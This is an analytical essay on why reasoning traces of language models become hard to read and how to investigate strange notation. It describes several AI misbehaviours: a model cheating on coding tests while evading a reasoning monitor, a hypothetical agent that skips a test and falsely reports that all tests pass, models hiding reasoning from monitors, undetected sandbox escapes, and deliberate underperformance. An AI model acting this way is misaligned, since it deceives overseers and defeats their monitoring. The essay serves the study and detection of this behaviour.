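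Suppose the model writes four traces for a multiple-choice question and one of them leads to the one-token answer B. If B has a probability of 0.9 after that trace and 0.3 after each of the others, the average is 0.45 and the reward is log(0.9/0.45) ≈ 0.69. If B has a probability of 0.9 after all four, the reward is zero, because the answer is no easier to predict from this trace than from the others. On average, the reward estimates the conditional mutual information I(*O*; *Z* | *X*), which is how much information the trace gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives.

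On its own, this reward could encourage a private code. A model could begin every trace that leads to A with "Well" and every trace that leads to B with "Now". The first word would then predict the answer perfectly but mean nothing to a human reader. The method discourages this by limiting how far the trained model's outputs after a given trace can drift from those of the original model:

maximise *R* subject to D(π_trained ‖ π_original) ≤ ε

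Here *R* summarises the rewards of the less informative traces, D measures the drift, and ε is the limit. The original model wouldn't have answered B just because a trace began with "Now", so giving the word that meaning adds to the drift. The limit makes a private code harder to develop, though not impossible. The method also caps each reward at the 75th percentile for its prompt, to focus training on the least informative traces.

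The researchers trained the model on GPQA questions in both rounds and tested it on three question sets. The table shows the results with ε = 1.

| Test | Score before compression | Score after compression | Lost score recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

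The traces became more informative while staying much shorter than the originals. But rewarding longer traces worked about as well as the new method in this experiment, so the compression results don't show that the more elaborate objective is necessary.

A coding experiment gives stronger evidence for the repair. The researchers started with a small model that had learned to pass the visible tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. The model cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the repair, the model cheated on 26.6% of problems, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, and false alarms stayed rare at 3.9%. Rewarding length instead produced reasoning traces of about the same length, but the monitor caught 3.9% of the cheating. When the researchers removed the repair's limit on drift, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but also flagged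 20.1% of legitimate solutions.

A model might also earn the reward by copying its final answer into the trace. When the researchers deleted such copies, the monitorability scores hardly changed.

The objective rewards information regardless of how readable it is. In the bug example, it might lead the model to mention again that it was skipping tests, but "skip rest (slow)" would be enough to satisfy the objective. The researchers say that legibility needs further work and that they don't yet know how well the gains persist with more training.

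*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) reports that three other training methods also generally improved measured monitorability, by amounts that varied with the model and the monitor. One of these methods rewards the model according to a monitor's judgements. Most developers try to avoid putting such direct pressure on what the reasoning text contains.

### Reasoning text exposed to grading

Anthropic has disclosed two things that could have influenced Mythos 5's reasoning style. First, its training data included synthetic data generated by other models. The card doesn't specify whether this included reasoning traces. If it did, Mythos 5 could have picked up another model's style by imitation, as the models DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs picked up language mixing.

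The second is that technical errors repeatedly exposed reasoning text to the system that calculates rewards. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's August estimates of how many training episodes this affected.

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
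| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Anthropic's earlier figure for Mythos Preview was about 8%, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The August figure covers only exposed episodes that Anthropic used for training, which may be why it is lower. Redwood Research also reports that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that Opus 4.6 had a separate, smaller error near the end of its training.

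Mowshowitz treats the August figures as lower bounds. Anthropic admits that it had thought almost all the leaks were fixed, then found more. It now aims to keep exposure below 0.1%, according to a news story on Webull.

The exposure probably doesn't explain why Mythos 5's text is dense, since Mythos Preview had almost twice the rate of exposure and its reasoning was easier to read. The more serious concern is the effect of exposure on the content of the reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes that exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, although the company found no evidence of more unfaithful reasoning.

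A grader that can see the reasoning text may penalise a model for writing down a bad plan. The model can then improve its reward by dropping the plan or by following it without writing it down. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes models learning to hide problematic reasoning while continuing the behaviour.

This is why a readable, innocent-looking trace is weaker evidence after such training. Suppose that a model has a bad plan in 10% of cases. Without pressure on its reasoning, it writes the plan down 80% of the time. If its trace looks clean, the chance that it has a bad plan is

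(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

Now suppose that training has taught it to write the plan down only 20% of the time. A clean trace then leaves the chance at

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8%,

which is close to the original 10%. The trace may look the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know how the model was trained to judge how much it proves.

Exposure doesn't always have this effect. According to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, models in some earlier studies learned to obscure their reasoning under pressure, while in others the text stayed legible. The effect on a Claude model would depend on what the graders rewarded in the exposed episodes, which the percentages alone don't show.

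## How the explanations compare across the cases

o3's odd words, R1's garbled passages and Mythos 5's card notation could each pass for a private language, but they probably have different causes. 1a3orn's typology of October 2025 lists six possible causes of strange reasoning text and suggests evidence that would help distinguish them. Several can apply to the same trace, and one can turn into another. A word that starts as an accident might later prove useful, for example, and training would then keep it for a different reason.

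### The typology and two additions

The most discussed explanation is that models develop a more efficient private language. A model might first use an ordinary word in a slightly odd sense, as o3 does with "watchers", and training might reward this because the new sense conveys more in fewer tokens. After enough of these shifts, outsiders could no longer follow the text. 1a3orn suggests checking the word frequencies, because in human languages they roughly follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, where the frequency of the *r*-th most common word is proportional to 1/(*r* + *b*)ᵃ. A vocabulary that a model uses for thinking should probably follow it too. But randomly typed letters and spaces also come close to it, so a good fit would be only weak evidence of a private language.

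Strange words might instead be by-products of training. 1a3orn calls them spandrels, after the biologists' term for a by-product of evolution. After a successful attempt, training makes everything in the attempt more likely, including words that didn't contribute to the success. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing the red socks from a winning match. Baherwani and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences for particular filler tokens, although the training produced no lasting benefit from filler.

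Meaningless tokens could also help by resetting the context. A model stuck on a bad approach can't delete its earlier text, but it can push that text further back by writing something else. In the o3 trace with "Ok I'm going insane", the next line is "Let's step back", and more sensible reasoning follows. If this explanation is right, strange tokens should come in large chunks. They should also be rarer in models that use tools, because a tool's output already interrupts the old line of thought.

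Gradual drift can occur even if the unusual language doesn't help the model. If nothing holds the language in place, it may change, as the speech of isolated islanders does over centuries. Forcing the model back into ordinary language should then not reduce its performance. 1a3orn thinks there is some loss and that drift is therefore not the whole explanation, but DeepSeek's small-model comparison is weak evidence of a loss.

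Two learned habits may also conflict, as when a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. These conflicts should happen mostly on unusual questions, such as ones that combine two subjects, and practice should reduce them.

The last explanation in the typology is deliberate concealment. 1a3orn doubts that a model would learn to do this unless training acted on the content of its reasoning. o3's word counts are also evidence against concealment. It used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as ordinary text does when it was answering science questions, but 6,943 times as often in alignment tests.

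The typology covers only what training does to a model. A reader also has to consider whether the model copied the notation from the task, or whether a fault in the software that serves the model produced it.

| Explanation | Does the text decode to task content? | Does removing it hurt? | Is it as common on harmless tasks? | Does it grow during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient private language | Yes, for someone who learns it | A great deal | Yes | Yes |
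| Leftovers | No | Little or not at all | Yes | It can |
| Context reset | No | Somewhat | Yes, on long problems | Yes, if it helps |
| Gradual drift | Yes, but meanings shift | As much as removing ordinary words | Yes | Yes |
| Conflicting habits | Partly | Probably little | Yes, on unusual questions | Not much |
| Deliberate concealment | Yes, with the key | Yes, if it carries reasoning | No | If training gives a reason to hide |
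| Notation from the task | Yes, with the prompt | Yes | Depends on the prompt | No |
| Serving fault | No | No, and it may help | Yes | No, but it varies by host |

1a3orn made only some of these predictions, and the others follow from how each explanation would work. If unusual notation becomes more common during training, that is evidence against the explanations based on conflicting habits, task notation and serving faults. If it is equally common on harmless tasks, that is evidence mainly against concealment.

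The effect of removing the trace is harder to interpret, because removal should lower performance under several explanations. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines removal with a paraphrase test and a test that replaces the trace with reasoning about an unrelated problem.

They tested this on versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think. One version had learned to reason in a fixed codebook, another to write irrelevant reasoning, and a third to justify an answer that the prompt had already given. The measurements distinguished these versions. The score for rewording is

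*S* = (log *p*′ − log *p*) / −(log *p*′ + log *p*)

where *p* is the probability of the answer after the original trace and *p*′ is its probability after the reworded one. Zero means that rewording made no difference, and a negative score suggests that the exact wording mattered. The formula exaggerates small changes when the model is nearly certain. A fall from 99% to 97% scores −0.50, while a fall from 50% to 30% scores only −0.27. A single score therefore means little without a healthy model for comparison, which Liu and colleagues use.

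### Where each case fits

- o3's vocabulary fits gradual drift best, because it grew and changed meaning during capabilities training and was common on science questions, while the long repeated loops look more like leftovers.
- R1's garbled passages fit a serving fault, because they disappeared on another host.
- Switching between human languages resembles the efficient-language explanation when a model moves to a language it handles better, but anyone with a dictionary can decode the result.
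- The ROT-13 model's traces decode to task content, as a concealed trace would with the key, but only because Fang and Marks trained the model to write that way.
- The tests of 28 ciphers count against concealment in a rare cipher, at least by the models that Guo and colleagues tested.
- The paraphrase tests count against a private language hidden in normal prose, at least one that gave the three Claude models a large benefit on maths.
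- Mythos 5's card puzzle text is mostly notation from the task mixed with shorthand, and its rows of skulls may be leftovers.

Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian don't fit any row well. The model probably replied in Russian because it had learned to imitate faulty examples in its fine-tuning data. 1a3orn expected the typology to have gaps, and imitation of flawed data seems to be one of the missing explanations.

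### Does outcome-based training make text unreadable by default?

Schoen has argued about this at length online with nostalgebraist and the typology's writer, but none of them thinks that models invent a new language from nothing, and all three regard the finished o3 as an extreme case. Schoen claims that without specific countermeasures, outcome-based reinforcement learning changes the meanings of words enough to make a model harder to monitor. The other two think the result depends on the details of training and on how the model wrote beforehand.

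Schoen's best evidence is o3, whose terms became more common and shifted in meaning before any safety training. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without readable examples, also mixed languages. In the comments on 1a3orn's typology, Schoen quotes a Meta report on a code model. According to the report, gibberish usually lowers rewards and declines early in reinforcement learning, but it can increase later, when some attempts that contain it succeed and training reinforces them.

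Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give the argument a mathematical form. They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = E*ₓ*[D_KL(P(*z*, *y* | *x*) ‖ π(*z*, *y* | *x*))]

where P is the distribution of human reasoning *z* and answers *y* for a problem *x*, and π is the model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match what people write. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit under outcome-based rewards, which ignore the trace. Under supervised fine-tuning it has a finite limit, because the model has to stay close to its examples. They stress that this shows what the training permits, not what it causes.

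They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, which seems to imply that readable reasoning must cost accuracy. But their measure includes the answers. Suppose that people get a problem wrong 10% of the time, and a model that reasons in exactly the same words as people gets it wrong 1% of the time, whatever it has written. Its drift is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.14.

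If the model is wrong only once in 10,000 attempts, its drift is about 0.60, and if it is never wrong, its drift is infinite. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the reasoning text need not change, but they argue that if a model wrote the wrong reasoning typical of people on a problem people can't solve, and still got the right answer, its words would have changed their meaning. But a model could also write correct reasoning, in plain English, that few people would have thought of. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that clear reasoning must be less accurate.

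Their experiment is more informative. They trained three small base models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. They trained each model five times with outcome-based rewards and five times to imitate worked solutions. Other small models then tried to guess the final answer from part of the trace, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the traces from reward training were harder to follow than those from imitation, even when the two versions had similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

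Sullivan and Koller think the reason is that the task was new to Llama and Gemma. Before training, Qwen already gave the right answer about 61% of the time, counting cases where it answered correctly and then kept writing, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. The figure was about 8% for Llama and about 3% for Gemma. Different runs of these two models were also worse at following one another's traces after reward training than after imitation, which suggests that reward training changed each run differently. If this holds for large models, a second model with the same training might not be a reliable monitor.

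Comparing three models on one set of problems can't establish the cause, since the models differ in many other ways. Imitating worked solutions may also have made the comparison traces unusually clear. The drift was mild, too. In the example that Sullivan and Koller highlight, a model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. That model gets fewer than a quarter of the problems right, so this could be an ordinary mistake rather than drift. They also cite Jose's paper as evidence of drift in large models, but don't mention the rerun in which R1's garbled text disappeared.

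The other side's best evidence is that many capable models still produce readable reasoning. Nostalgebraist lists Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, and says that some of them are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. The typology's writer adds that o3 and the GPT-5 models are too closely related to count as separate evidence. Readers don't agree about every model on the list, though, since Jose named Grok 4 in 2025 among the models with strange reasoning.

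Much odd text also makes sense once a reader knows the habits behind it. The typology's writer studied DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning about puzzles whose events had animal names. In longer traces, the model drops verbs and spaces and abbreviates the names, probably in imitation of human shorthand. This style looks like a response to the length penalty that DeepSeek used in training, but the abbreviations didn't save tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and one abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out.

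A Chinese phrase in another trace supports this. The characters 也不知到 make no sense, but they sound the same as 也不知道, "also don't know". People who type Chinese by its sound can easily pick the wrong character. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from text that people had typed in a hurry.

This explains DeepSeek's shorthand better than it explains "disclaim disclaim illusions", which doesn't resemble personal notes. One participant in the discussion, though, compared o3's traces from before safety training to notes on a phone, written in a personal shorthand that had evolved until nobody else could read it. A reader might get better at reading text like that with familiarity, but would need many examples, and OpenAI has published only a few.

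Claude's readable English is the most disputed evidence. Schoen attributes it to pressure on the reasoning text, whether intended or not. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it directly rewarded the reasoning of models before Claude 4.5, and that later models learned from those models' traces before reinforcement learning. Anthropic also accidentally exposed reasoning to graders, which may have added to the pressure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses the same kind of mistake at OpenAI, so readable traces from OpenAI's newer models may not be clean evidence either.

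Nostalgebraist instead takes Claude's history to show that a model that starts out readable can stay readable without further pressure. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) offers some support. It finds that outcome-based rewards alone don't ensure reasoning that an outside reader can follow to the same answer, but that supervised training on a small set of good traces beforehand helps substantially.

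Nostalgebraist also objects that Schoen's view seems to rule nothing out, because unreadable reasoning counts as evidence for it and readable reasoning is attributed to countermeasures that nobody outside the company can see. Schoen makes a similar complaint about attributing each model's strange reasoning to a separate technical fault. Both complaints are fair, because developers publish so little about how they train their models. A better test would be to show readable examples to only one of two copies of a large model, then give both copies the same outcome-based training and publish traces from every stage.

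For now, o3 is good evidence that this training can change a model's language considerably, and the readable models are good evidence that developers can avoid the most severe changes. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as the default. Readable reasoning may well be the default if readable starting examples are a normal part of training, but Schoen's view looks stronger if they count as a countermeasure.

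Readable reasoning is also not always more revealing. A comment on *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* points out that *Monitoring Monitorability* found o3 easier to monitor than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was known for its clean reasoning traces.

### Why benign explanations are common, and how common they are

Strange traces that have been explained usually have ordinary causes, partly because such causes are so common. Models are trained on huge amounts of shorthand, jargon and mixed-language writing, and many companies run them with varying care.

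A private code also has drawbacks. One commenter on the typology noted that a model could hide three bits of information in its choice among eight near-synonyms, such as calling a plan "robust", "clear" or "smart". 1a3orn replied that these words already differ in useful ways, so a model has little reason to build a separate code from them. The model would have to give up some of their ordinary meaning and decode them correctly in later steps.

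It is much harder to say how often the explanation is benign. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes a "measurement gap" that arises because companies typically conceal the raw reasoning of closed models. Outsiders mostly see traces from open-weight models and excerpts that a company chose to publish. People are more likely to report bizarre excerpts than shorthand they understood at once, so the public record probably understates how common benign cases are. But passages that nobody has been able to decode, including much of o3's text, cannot be counted as either benign or sinister.

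A code that nobody detects would not be counted at all. Suppose that a fraction *p* of odd traces contain a code and that an investigation finds a code, when there is one, with probability *d*. The chance of finding none in *n* independent traces is

(1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

If researchers checked 100 randomly chosen traces and found no codes, they could be 95% confident that their method would detect codes in fewer than about 3% of all traces. The share of traces that contain codes would also be below about 3% if the method finds every code, but it could be as high as 30% if the method finds only one in ten. The actual evidence is much weaker because it consists of only a handful of independent cases, none of them chosen at random.

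The value of *d* also depends on the code. It is close to 1 for ROT-13, but close to 0 for a message hidden in normal prose unless someone runs a specific test, such as the paraphrase tests on Claude. Even those tests could miss a small effect.

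## What to check when a trace contains unexplained notation

It makes sense to start with the quick checks, particularly those that can end an investigation. A text search takes seconds and may show that the model copied a strange string from its prompt, whereas an experiment on whether the string affects the answer can take days.

| Check | Reason | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the raw trace and the settings | Later checks depend on the exact text, and models and hosts change | The raw trace |
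| 2. Search the prompt and tool results for the string | The model may have copied it | The session log |
| 3. Rerun the prompt on a second deployment | A software fault has no meaning to decode | Two hosts for the same model |
| 4. Decode the text, and have a second reader decode it independently | One reader can easily find a pattern in noise | The text |
| 5. Compare the decoded content with the model's actions | Actions can confirm or contradict a reading | The session log |
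| 6. Count the pattern on harmless and sensitive tasks | A code for hiding things should be rare where there is nothing to hide | Many raw traces |
| 7. Test whether the text affects the answer | The text may do nothing | A way to edit the trace and let the model continue |
| 8. Find out when the pattern appeared in training | Its origin may explain it | The developer's training records and saved versions of the model |

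Most of these checks need only text or the ability to run the model. Editing a trace usually requires open weights or the developer's help, and only the developer can look back through training. If a company shows customers only summaries, outsiders can't even save the raw trace.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on an open-weight model. It asks the agent to fix a bug in its payroll software and make all 40 tests pass. The agent replies that all 40 tests pass, but its long trace contains lines such as "QX-7 off 1h, tz. t14 → velk. suite green". An engineer can guess that "tz" means time zone and "t14" means test 14, but does not recognize "QX-7" or "velk", and "velk" appears six times.

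The engineer saves the exact characters of the trace, along with the model version, the host, the sampling settings and the rest of the session. Nostalgebraist could link R1's garbled traces to a single host only because Jose had saved such records. The whole session matters because a model's style may change as it works. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute found preliminary evidence that the model reasons less legibly in the later turns of a long task. In the same tests, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks, so a log of summaries may have large gaps.

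A search then finds "QX-7" in a tool result, where it is the name of a payroll record that test 14 uses. "Velk" appears only in the trace. The search has to cover everything the model could read, including system prompts, retrieved files and messages from other agents. The UK institute noticed more unclear phrases in Astra's reasoning than in earlier models' reasoning, but expects that some would make sense to a reader with the right context.

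Next, the engineer runs the same prompt 60 times on each of two hosts. "Velk" appears in 14 traces from one host and 12 from the other, so a fault at a single host can't explain it. Rare patterns need many reruns. If a pattern occurs in one trace in 20, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 20 reruns, and it takes 59 reruns to bring that chance below 5%.

The obvious decoding rules don't help with "velk". ROT-13, for example, turns it into "iryx". The engineer copies out the six passages, removes the edits that follow them, and concludes from context that "velk" means to skip a test. A colleague who hasn't heard this theory reads the same passages and writes "leave out for now". They had decided beforehand how close two answers had to be to count as a match, because the definition is easy to loosen afterwards.

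The second reader can also be a language model, even one less capable than the model it reads. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a far more capable reasoning model.

### Guarding against meaning in noise

People and language models can find a plausible meaning for almost any word in context. The engineer can measure this tendency by inserting an invented word, such as "morb", at random points in other traces and asking the same readers to decode it. If they translate "morb" with equal confidence, their agreement about "velk" is weak evidence that they decoded it correctly.

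It also helps to form a theory of the notation from some of the passages and test it on the rest. OpenAI's researchers faced a similar problem when they measured whether a monitor could tell that a hint had changed a model's answer, because some apparent changes are random variation. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a "cross-fit" filter that makes these estimates less sensitive to noise. Cross-fitting generally means selecting cases with one part of the data and measuring the effect with another, so that the same noise doesn't affect both steps.

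Searching for many patterns makes false discoveries more likely. If an engineer tests 200 odd words for a difference between harmless and sensitive tasks, and accepts any result that chance would produce at most 5% of the time, about ten words will pass even if none of them means anything. Any word that passes needs a second test on new traces.

### Comparing the reading with the actions

The agent's edit history shows that it marked test 14 to be skipped, and the final test report lists 39 passes and one skip. Both records fit the decoded text and contradict the agent's reply.

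The engineer has to check the final version of the code, because a model may try something questionable and then undo it. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, some innocent traces looked suspicious to a monitor because they described temporary hacks that the model later reversed. Missing context can also mislead a reader. In another test, a monitor saw only the reasoning text, so it missed a later message in which the user had approved an action.

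A model's actions can also show what its trace leaves out. When OpenAI instructed models to secretly sabotage its software, monitors that could see the models' actions caught much more than monitors that saw only the models' reasoning.

The company then looks at 200 runs in which the agent skipped a test. The instructions allowed skipping in 120 of them and forbade it in the other 80. "Velk" appears in 41 of the permitted cases and 27 of the forbidden ones, which is about 34% of each. The agent therefore doesn't seem to save the word for runs where it breaks the rules. The company counts only runs with a skipped test because "velk" would otherwise seem to be associated with whichever tasks led the agent to skip more tests.

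With samples of this size, the 95% interval for the difference is about 13 percentage points either way, so a small preference for "velk" in the forbidden cases could have gone unnoticed.

### Updating the odds

Suppose the company had only the original trace, without any reruns. Bayes' rule in odds form shows how much each piece of evidence should change the engineer's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

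The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if "velk" means "skip", divided by its probability if the word has no settled meaning. The numbers below are illustrative, and the calculation ignores other possible meanings.

| Evidence | Probability if it means "skip" | Probability if it has no settled meaning | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1:4 (20%) |
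| One reader answers "skip" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 3:2 (60%) |
| Another reader agrees | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 3:1 (75%) |
| The next edit skips test 14 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 9:1 (90%) |

The second reader's answer counts for less because both readers saw the same six passages. If the context misled one of them, it would probably mislead the other too. The correct probabilities for the second answer therefore take the first into account:

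likelihood ratio = P(second answer | first answer, "skip") / P(second answer | first answer, no settled meaning)

An engineer who treated the two answers as independent would multiply by 6 twice and get final odds of 27:1, a probability of about 96%. Those odds are three times the correct ones. If both readers were copies of the same language model with the same instructions, the second answer would add almost no evidence. The edit counts as separate evidence only because the readers hadn't seen it.

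The reruns would add evidence, but 26 traces from one prompt are not 26 independent cases, because the same test fails in all of them.

The 90% applies only to the word's meaning. Whether the agent uses the word to conceal skipped tests is a separate question that needs its own prior odds. The similar rates in permitted and forbidden cases are evidence against concealment.

### Checks that need more access

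Because the model has open weights, the company can change the trace and let the model continue from it. The company replaces all six uses of "velk" with another word, stops the trace just before the edit, and generates 100 continuations for each version.

| Word in the trace | Continuations that skip test 14 |
|---|---|
| velk | 91 |
| skip | 90 |
| morb | 38 |
| fix | 7 |

This example combines the ideas behind the removal test and the paraphrase test. Its invented results would show that "velk" affects what the model does and that a plain English word has the same effect. If "morb" had also led to 91 skips, the model would have been relying on the rest of the trace rather than on the word. If neither "skip" nor any other ordinary word could replace "velk", the word might carry information that the readers had missed, and the company could then try reading the model's internal states.

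Finally, the developer searches its training data and saved versions of the model. "Velk" first appears after supervised fine-tuning on example traces from a software firm whose bug tracker used "velk" as a label for skipped tests. The false report instead comes from a reinforcement learning grader that counted skipped tests as passes. The word was harmless, but investigating it led the developer to a fault that would have been just as serious if the trace had been in plain English.

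Developers may already have much of the material for such a search. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it monitors episodes during reinforcement learning and filters fine-tuning data with the same tools. Outsiders can sometimes get closer to this evidence by working inside a company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems under such an arrangement.

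### Asking the model for an explanation

It would be quicker to ask the agent what "velk" means. Suppose it answers that the word is short for "verified and locked". The answer is plausible, but it implies that test 14 ran and passed, which the test report contradicts. An explanation like this is a theory to check, but it proves nothing by itself. Some models, like o3, can't explain their odd words at all.

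The reasons a model gives in its trace can also leave out what influenced its answer, so a reader could understand every word and still be wrong about why the model gave that answer. In some of its tests, OpenAI changed one detail of a task and checked whether a monitor could tell that the detail had affected the answer. On a set of health questions and a set of tasks involving destructive actions, the detail changed how often Astra gave particular answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the detail.

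### When to escalate

Most odd notation only needs to be logged. Three findings justify sending the saved session to the developer, or to someone who can restrict the model while others investigate.

One reason to report a trace is that its decoded text contradicts the visible answer. The payroll company should report the problem as soon as it has compared the trace with the test report, even if it is only 75% sure what "velk" means, because the false claim about the tests matters wherever the word came from.

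Notation that is concentrated on sensitive tasks also deserves attention, even if nobody can decode it. If "velk" had appeared in 48 of the 80 forbidden cases (60%), its rate would have been 26 percentage points higher than in the permitted cases, with an interval of about 14 points either way. That difference still wouldn't prove concealment, because sensitive tasks may simply use different vocabulary.

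The last case is text that affects results and resists decoding. This would be especially notable if the model needed its written reasoning to solve the problem. OpenAI tested whether Astra could secretly solve hard maths problems while doing a software task and hide the answers in its code. It chose problems for which Astra normally needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected the maths every time. Doing that much reasoning in undecipherable text would therefore be a new and worrying ability. The monitor was already looking for irrelevant maths, so the test is weaker evidence about hidden reasoning on other subjects.

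Penalising content in reasoning text can change the wording without changing the behaviour, so a developer should fix the cause of a problem instead of just training the odd text away.

### Reasoning that leaves no text to check

A model may do the important reasoning without writing it down. In one experiment, OpenAI's researchers instructed Astra to attack a decoy target. A monitor that read only the reasoning text caught every successful attack. When the researchers merely told Astra that this monitor was present, the model wrote much less and the monitor caught far fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no reasoning text. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught them all.

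A trace can also be readable and leave out only the incriminating part. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares this to a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read their notebook, but can still use it for train schedules, which help with the plot without revealing it. Someone who decoded the notebook correctly would find only the train schedules.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explains why OpenAI made reasoning text its main way to check how its models behave. If training rewards results and leaves the reasoning unsupervised, a model has no direct incentive to hide bad ideas there. This argument addresses only the model's incentives. Pachocki says OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons: reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise; models are getting better at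 manipulating their own reasoning; and they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

OpenAI's November 2026 study, by Pachocki and colleagues, links the last two causes to stages of a model's development. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve what a model can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over the reasoning it writes.

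The study measures pretraining by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token in ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens. A lower perplexity is better. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

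One plausible reason for the link is that people often publish answers without their working, so a model has to do some of the working internally to predict those answers well. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity do better without written reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. If the relationship holds, the problem will be hard to avoid, because lowering perplexity is the basic aim of pretraining.

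Architecture can also move reasoning out of the text. With recurrent depth, which OpenAI reportedly used in Astra, a model runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. For example, an 80-layer model that ran 20 of its layers four times would have an effective depth of 60 + 4 × 20 = 140 layers, so it could take more dependent steps before it had to write anything down.

Kahn reported in September 2026 that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Pachocki replied that monitoring could become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on changes like this one.

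Researchers still disagree about why Astra became harder to monitor. OpenAI's researchers attribute the change to greater capability, but *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop in monitorability is too large for capability alone to explain. Outsiders can't settle this without details of Astra's training that OpenAI hasn't published.

Astra may also be able to leave more work unwritten than the September tests suggested. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK institute's December findings, the limit is now maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from the institute's earlier estimate of about 31. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice has developers file information about monitorability with the EU's AI Office, though this doesn't necessarily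 help the public.

If the payroll agent had skipped test 14 without writing about it, the edit history and test report would still have shown the skip. Actions are the best remaining evidence when the reasoning is missing, but they aren't always enough. In the institute's least protected simulated sandbox, a monitor that saw only actions missed 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

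Deliberate underperformance is even harder to detect, because a wrong answer may look like an honest mistake. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test and avoid detection, a monitor of its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra got wrong only under those instructions. The same monitor flagged nearly all such questions for GPT-5.6 Sol.
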